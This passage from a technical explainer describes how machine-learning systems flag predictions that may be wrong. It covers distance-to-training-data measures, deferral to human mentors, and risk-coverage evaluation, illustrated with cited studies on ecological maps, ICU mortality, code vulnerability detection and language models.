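A system can pass a flagged case to another model or to a person, but this helps only if the recipient knows more about such cases. A doctor who has treated many 40-year-olds can fill the gap in the four-patient training set, unlike another model trained on the same patients. In emergencies such as an imminent car collision, waiting may be more dangerous than acting on a doubtful prediction, so Ruggieri and Pugnana recommend telling the user the prediction is uncertain instead.

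The cost of review should influence the threshold. Suppose a wrong prediction costs $100 and a $5 review always finds the right answer. Review is then worthwhile whenever the prediction has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. A conformal p-value doesn't measure that chance, so the engineer has to estimate it from cases with known outcomes.

How the system presents a flagged case also affects how well people perform. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite an experiment in which people did better when the system told them it was deferring to them but withheld its prediction.

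### Asking a mentor about unfamiliar inputs

A system can also learn from the help it receives. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that, for each input in a series, either chooses an action or asks a mentor what to do. Some mistakes are catastrophic, meaning irreparable. The agent never observes how risky its actions were, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

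Their main assumption, *local generalization*, resembles a Lipschitz bound. Let $\mu(x, y)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $y$ at input $x$, and let $\pi(x)$ be the mentor's action there. For some constant $L$ and any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$|\mu(x, \pi(x)) - \mu(x, \pi(x'))| \ \le\ L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

If the nearest input the mentor has answered is at distance ρ, copying that answer adds at most $L\rho$ to the risk of catastrophe. Here ρ is the empty-ball radius when the training set is the inputs the mentor has answered.

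If the agent asks only when ρ exceeds a fixed threshold, the small risks from the cases it doesn't ask about add up, so the threshold may have to be very low. Suppose $L$ is 0.001 per year of age and the agent treats 10,000 patients. To guarantee that copying adds no more than 1% to the total risk, the threshold would have to be 0.001 years, or about nine hours. There is room between ages 0 and 100 for about 100,000 patients at least that far apart, so the agent might have to ask about all 10,000.

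Plaut and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. Without further assumptions, any agent that asks a mentor about a shrinking share of inputs will, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one.

Their positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. Under their algorithm, the share of inputs on which the agent asks for help approaches zero as the number of inputs grows. So does the *regret*, which is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole series minus the agent's. The algorithm doesn't need to know $L$. Because the guarantee compares the agent with the mentor, it offers little protection if the mentor is careless.

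For example, suppose the mentor gives patients treatment A below a certain age and treatment B above it, and the agent doesn't know the cutoff. The guarantee covers this class of policies if the patients' ages come from distributions that aren't too concentrated, but not if an adversary chooses each patient's exact age.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents whose actions permanently change the situations they face later. There, both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per step approaches zero.

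## Checking that the flag finds wrong predictions

To check whether the flag finds wrong predictions, an engineer has to run it on cases with known answers and count how many of the model's errors it catches. Many tests instead count how many inputs from another source it catches, but a flag can do very well on those tests and still be almost useless for finding errors.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

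Suppose we test a flag on 900 familiar inputs and 100 from another source, and the model is wrong on 10% of each.

| Source | Prediction | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | right | 40 | 770 |
| Familiar | wrong | 5 | 85 |
| Other | right | 85 | 5 |
| Other | wrong | 10 | 0 |

The flag marks 95 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs and only 5% of the familiar ones, so its AUROC for telling the two apart is 0.95. But it marks only 15 of the 100 wrong predictions. It marks 14% of all inputs, so marking the same share at random would catch about 14 wrong predictions. Its AUROC for wrong predictions is 0.51.

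Now suppose the model is wrong on 60 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs, and the flag fires on 57 of those 60 and on 38 of the other 40. It then catches 62 of 150 errors, or 41%. This figure is higher only because the model is worse on the unfamiliar inputs. The flag is no better than before, and it still doesn't separate correct predictions from wrong ones within the unfamiliar group, where 60% of both the flagged and the unflagged predictions are wrong. An engineer who mixes sources in a test should therefore also report how well the flag finds errors within each source.

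### The risk-coverage curve

A *risk-coverage curve* shows how the error rate falls as the system accepts fewer predictions. *Coverage* is the share of predictions the system accepts, and *risk* is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. To draw the curve, we sort the test predictions by radius and accept them one at a time, starting with the smallest radius.

| Radius of the prediction added | Right or wrong | Coverage | Risk |
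|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.3 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.5 | wrong | 30% | 33% |
| 0.6 | right | 40% | 25% |
| 0.8 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 1.1 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 1.5 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 2.0 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 3.1 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 4.0 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

If staff have time to review three cases in ten, the system can run at a coverage of 70%. The risk is then 14%, less than half the 30% risk without the flag. The left end of the curve is noisy because it is computed from very few predictions. A single error at a radius of 0.5 raises the risk there from 0% to 33%.

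The average of the ten risks, roughly the area under the curve, is 19%. Sorting at random would give 30% on average, and a perfect ranking, with all three errors last, would give 6%. The AUROC for errors is 0.71, because the wrong prediction has the larger radius in 15 of the 21 pairs of one wrong and one right prediction. The AUROC doesn't depend on how often the model is wrong, whereas the curve shows the error rate users will experience.

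*Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction* (Nicora, Rios and colleagues, 2022) describes an equivalent plot, the *accuracy-rejection curve*, which shows accuracy against the share of predictions rejected.

The radius is worth adding only if it lowers the curve that the model's confidence already gives, so the test should draw the curves with and without the radius on the same predictions. The test also needs inputs from inside gaps, which gap splits can supply.

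### One neighbour or many on environmental maps

Some of the clearest evidence for the radius comes from mapping. Ecologists measure a quantity at a few places, train a model to predict it from climate, and apply the model to a whole continent. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, build on a method by Meyer and Pebesma from 2021 that marks the *area of applicability*, the part of the map where the model's measured accuracy should hold:

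1. Standardise each variable and multiply it by its importance to the model.
2. Split the training places into groups, or folds. For each place, find the distance to the nearest training place in another fold.
3. Discard unusually large distances and take the largest one left as the threshold.
4. Exclude every place on the map that is further than this from all training places.

This is an empty-ball radius with a threshold. Schumacher and colleagues tested it on an invented quantity computed from climate data, so they knew the true value at all 82,405 points on a map of Europe. They trained a *random forest*, which averages many decision trees, on 100 places, chosen either at random or in ten clusters of ten. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error.

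| Training places | Share of the map accepted | Error on the whole map | Error on the accepted part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.1% | 0.10 | 0.044 |
| Clustered | 96.1% | 0.11 | 0.078 |

With random places, the 10% of the map that the threshold excluded contained more than four-fifths of the total squared error. With clustered places, the excluded 4% contained about half.

Inside the accepted area, the number of nearby training places predicted the error better than the distance to the nearest one. This number, the *local point density*, counts the training places within the threshold distance, like the fixed-radius count in the earlier work on data coverage. Schumacher and colleagues used cross-validation to learn how the error depends on each measure, then compared the expected errors with the true ones. The nearest distance explained 57% of the variation in the true error for random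 places and 40% for clustered ones, while the local point density explained 74% and 71%.

These percentages are average errors over groups of points with similar scores, so they don't show how well either measure ranks individual predictions. The test also favours both measures because the invented quantity depends on climate without noise, so most errors come from gaps in the training data. Schumacher and colleagues expect a weaker relationship in noisier data.

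### Adding the neighbours' answers

Neither the nearest distance nor the count uses the training outcomes. *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (Shahbazi and Asudeh, 2022) combines the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour with the disagreement among the k neighbours' labels.

The first part of their score, $P_o$, estimates the probability that an input is an outlier. They compute the share of training examples whose k-th neighbour distance is no larger than the input's, and compare it with a cutoff based on a rough guess of the share of training examples that are outliers. Suppose the guess is 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so the expected cutoff is 80%. If the input's distance is at least as large as those of 90% of the training examples, the input is one standard deviation above the cutoff, and $P_o$ is 0.84.

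For two classes, the second part is the *entropy* of the neighbours' labels. If a share $p$ of the neighbours belongs to one class,

$$P_u = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This is 0 when all the neighbours agree and 1 when they split evenly. If one of ten neighbours disagrees, it is 0.47. Shahbazi and Asudeh combine the two parts in two ways:

$$\text{strong} = P_o P_u, \qquad \text{weak} = P_o + P_u - P_o P_u.$$

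In the example, the strong score is 0.39 and the weak score is 0.92. The strong score is high only when the input is both isolated and surrounded by conflicting labels, while either problem alone raises the weak score.

The formulas treat the two parts as independent probabilities, which is doubtful. The nearest neighbours of an isolated input are spread over a wider region, so they are more likely to belong to different classes. Entropy isn't a probability of error either. If one in ten similar cases belongs to the other class, the entropy is about 0.47 bits, but predicting the majority class would be wrong only about 10% of the time. The scores can still be useful for ranking predictions.

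Shahbazi and Asudeh tested both scores on one synthetic and seven real datasets, with several types of model. Errors became more common as either score rose. In one test, they trained models to predict altitude from latitude and longitude on samples of 10,000 points from Danish roads, then tested the models at 6,400 points spread evenly over the area, with true altitudes from a public service. This is a good way to test a flag because it provides correct answers even in gaps in the training data.

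Few data sets allow this. For several others, Shahbazi and Asudeh removed the outliers from each sample before splitting it, then put them all in the test set. This guarantees that the test set contains isolated inputs, but it probably exaggerates the benefit, since in normal use such inputs are rarer and some would be in the training set. The published results are for the combined scores, so we can't tell how much the radius contributes. The comparison with conformal prediction and class probabilities uses only one synthetic data set.

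### Checking how the model did on similar cases

Another signal is the model's record on similar inputs. Nicora and colleagues accept a prediction only if it passes both a *density check*, which tests whether the input resembles the training data, and a *local-fit check*, which measures how often the model was right on the nearest training examples. Their density check compares each variable separately with the training classes' ranges. It needs little memory, but it misses inputs that fall in a gap inside a class's range or that combine ordinary values in unusual ways.

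They trained a random forest on male intensive-care patients to predict which patients would die in hospital. The test set had 3,166 patients, 72% of them women. For comparison, they flagged predictions using the forest's own uncertainty.

| Check | Predictions accepted | Wrong among accepted | Wrong among flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 15% | – |
| Density and local fit | 45% | 0% | 27% |
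| Forest's uncertainty | 68% | 6% | 34% |

The published counts for the first check leave out ten deaths that the model failed to predict. If all ten were among the accepted predictions, 0.7% of the accepted predictions would be wrong instead of none.

The combined check accepted 44% of the predictions for women and 47% of those for men, so it barely responded to the absence of women from the training data. It still flagged almost every wrong prediction, the opposite of the flag in the invented example, but it also flagged 47% of the correct ones. Only eight of the 1,424 patients it accepted died, so it mainly accepted patients at very low risk.

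The table doesn't show which check is better, because each row is a single point on a risk-coverage curve and the points have different coverages. A stricter threshold on the forest's uncertainty would accept fewer predictions and might let through fewer errors. Nicora and colleagues also don't separate the contributions of the two parts of their check.

An engineer should measure local fit on held-out examples where possible. A model that has memorised its training set is right on every training neighbour, so a check that used training examples would accept all of its predictions.

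### The same distance tested on both questions

*Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, 2026) tests how well distance finds unfamiliar inputs and errors. It trains models to detect security vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. The data pair each vulnerable function with its repaired version, so guessing is right half the time. The 845 test pairs include some that resemble the training data, some from software projects absent from it, some with new patterns of repair, and some with vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024.

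The score is the angular distance from an input to the nearest training example, in whitened features from an early layer of CodeBERT, a language model for code. Its average AUROC for recognising the three unfamiliar groups was 0.739. With CodeBERT trained on the task, the average was at most 0.735. But the trained model's distances gave an AUROC of only 0.593 for finding its own errors. The researchers had chosen the layer and k to recognise unfamiliar groups, so other choices might find errors better.

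They also sorted the test functions by distance and divided them into ten equal groups.

| Test functions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nearest tenth | 83.4% |
| Nearest three-tenths | 71.6% |
| Farthest four-tenths | 53.4% |
| Farthest tenth | 47.9% |
| All | 61.4% |

Accuracy falls by more than 35 percentage points from the nearest tenth to the farthest, but much of that difference comes from the nearest tenth alone. The second and third tenths have an average accuracy of only about 66%. This is why the AUROC can still be below 0.6.

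Ievtushenko and colleagues suggest abstaining on the 40% of functions farthest from the training data. This would raise accuracy on the remaining functions from 61.4% to about 67%. They give 71.6%, but that is the accuracy on the nearest 30%, so reaching it requires rejecting 70% of the functions.

Functions with vulnerabilities from 2024 were the farthest from the training data, with an average distance of 0.705. Functions from unfamiliar projects were closer, at about 0.65, but had the most errors. Their accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 57.4% for the 2024 group.

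### Intervals can be valid without finding errors

For models that predict numbers, some tests check whether an interval around the prediction contains the true value as often as it should. *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Yu, Ho and Wang, 2025) makes the interval's width proportional to the typical distance from the input to its K nearest training examples. Its networks learn from both measurements and a known physical equation. The table gives the share of true values that fell inside intervals meant to contain 95% of them.

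| Basis of the width | 2D problem: raw | 2D problem: adjusted | 3D problem: raw | 3D problem: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between inputs | 100% | 96% | 100% | 95% |
| Distance between features | 84% | 95% | 12% | 92% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 42% | 97% | 99% | 95% |

The raw figures mostly reflect units, since a distance of 0.2 between inputs needn't correspond to an error of 0.2. The adjustment divides each error on a calibration set by its distance and takes roughly the 95th percentile of these ratios. Multiplying a new input's distance by this number gives how far the interval extends on either side of the prediction.

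The adjusted intervals come close to the target for every method, as expected from the rank argument for conformal p-values. Replacing every distance with 1 would also give intervals that contain about 95% of the true values, but they would all have the same width and so couldn't distinguish good predictions from bad ones. A test of whether distance helps find errors therefore has to check whether the errors are larger where the intervals are wider.

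### Near the training data but wrong

When labels are noisy or classes overlap, a prediction can be wrong no matter how small the radius is. Disagreement among the neighbours' labels reveals these problems, but not a mistake that all the neighbours share, such as a clerk entering the wrong code for a whole ward. Someone has to check a sample of the labels to find that kind of mistake.

The vulnerability data are an extreme case of overlap. A function and its repair may differ by a single line, so they can be almost the same point in feature space and still have opposite correct answers. Ievtushenko and colleagues tried to explain false alarms on repaired functions by comparing the distances to vulnerable and to repaired training examples. Among the repaired test functions, the ratio of these distances separated false alarms from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.636. But a false alarm on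 a repaired function means that the model answered "vulnerable", so the model's answer alone would separate the two perfectly. A developer who receives an alert needs to know whether it is true, and the ratio may not show this, because functions that really are vulnerable may also be close to vulnerable examples.

Some kinds of input are harder for a model than others at about the same distance from the training data. In the same experiment, accuracy was 72.2% for one kind of flaw, writing outside the allotted memory, and 54.2% for another, using memory after releasing it. Their average distances were almost equal, at 0.546 and 0.566. A local-fit check can catch this problem, because the model will also have been wrong on similar held-out cases.

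A change in the relation between input and outcome is harder to detect. Suppose children now respond better to treatment B because of a new drug. A new 8-year-old still has a radius of 2, the neighbours' labels still agree, and the model was right about those neighbours, so every signal computed from the old data indicates that the prediction is safe. Only new outcomes can reveal the change, so the hospital has to keep comparing predictions with outcomes after it starts using the model.

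People can also build inputs to mislead a model. Some of these inputs stay close to real training examples, so a small radius does not protect against a deliberate attack.

### Far from the training data but right

A flag raises a false alarm when a simple pattern continues across a gap. Schumacher and colleagues note that even a single training example can be enough for an accurate prediction if there is little noise and the outcome changes slowly in that region. Knowledge from outside the examples can also cause false alarms. In the two-dimensional problem, Yu, Ho and Wang trained their network on 300 measurements, but also required it to satisfy the physical equation at 1,024 other points. The distance to the nearest measurement does not reflect what the network learned at those points.

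Agreement between different types of model is some evidence that a prediction is sound. If the line and the parabola in the risk-score example had agreed about the 40-year-old, the large radius would have been less worrying. But similar models can make the same error. In a simulation, Nicora and colleagues moved one class away from its training data. Flagging by the forest's uncertainty then missed most of the misclassified points and flagged points in an area where most predictions were correct.

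Labelled cases from the gap are better evidence. If a model is right on all 30 cases chosen at random from the gap, we can be 95% confident that its error rate there is below 10%. The engineer can then add these cases to the reference set for the distance search, even though the model never trained on them. The distance then measures how far an input is from cases where someone has checked the model.

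### Language models

People who need to flag a language model's answers rarely have access to its training data, so they have to measure distance to other examples. One option is the smaller set used for *fine-tuning*, the extra training that adapts a model to a task. Ievtushenko and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, a seven-billion-parameter model, on their pairs of functions. They used distances computed with CodeBERT, a much smaller model, to rank Qwen's errors.

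Accuracy fell from 68.0% on the tenth of test functions nearest the training data to 53.9% on the farthest tenth, while the model's average confidence fell only from about 0.81 to 0.78. But distance separated wrong predictions from right ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.556. Confidence may still be the better signal, because it could separate right from wrong predictions within each tenth. CodeBERT takes less than 5 milliseconds per function, so the check is fast, but distance is too weak a signal to be the only safeguard.

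*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) studies models that learn to predict their own accuracy. It measures how unfamiliar a test question is by the average distance to the 100 nearest questions in a training data set. A separate model turns each question into 1,024 numbers, so that questions with similar meanings are close together. This measure doesn't need access to the language model's internal features, but two questions can be similar in meaning and differ greatly in difficulty.

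Another substitute is a record of earlier questions and how well models answered them. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) studies systems that choose which language model should answer a question. For each new question, one of its tests finds the 100 nearest questions in a benchmark and averages each model's recorded scores and costs on them. This is a local-fit check, and it needs no training data. But one of the benchmarks has only 80 questions, so the test always uses all of them and gives the same estimate for every new question.

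*From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) predicts errors without a reference set, using features such as the probability the model assigns to the question's text. Improbable text may be unlike the training data, but this measure has the same weakness as using likelihood to detect unfamiliar images. For small models, features of the whole sentence contained most of the useful information. For larger models, measuring the particular phrase that a reader might misunderstand often helped, but someone has to identify that phrase first.

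*The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) measures distances inside the language model itself, from the model's internal state to a central point for each candidate answer. It looks at wrong answers to open questions. When the model could still pick the right option in a multiple-choice version of the question, the right answer's central point was typically the closest or second closest to the model's state. For the other wrong answers, it typically ranked fourth to eighth. The model's confidence didn't show this difference. Computing the rank requires knowing the right answer, so the rank can help explain past errors but can't flag new ones.
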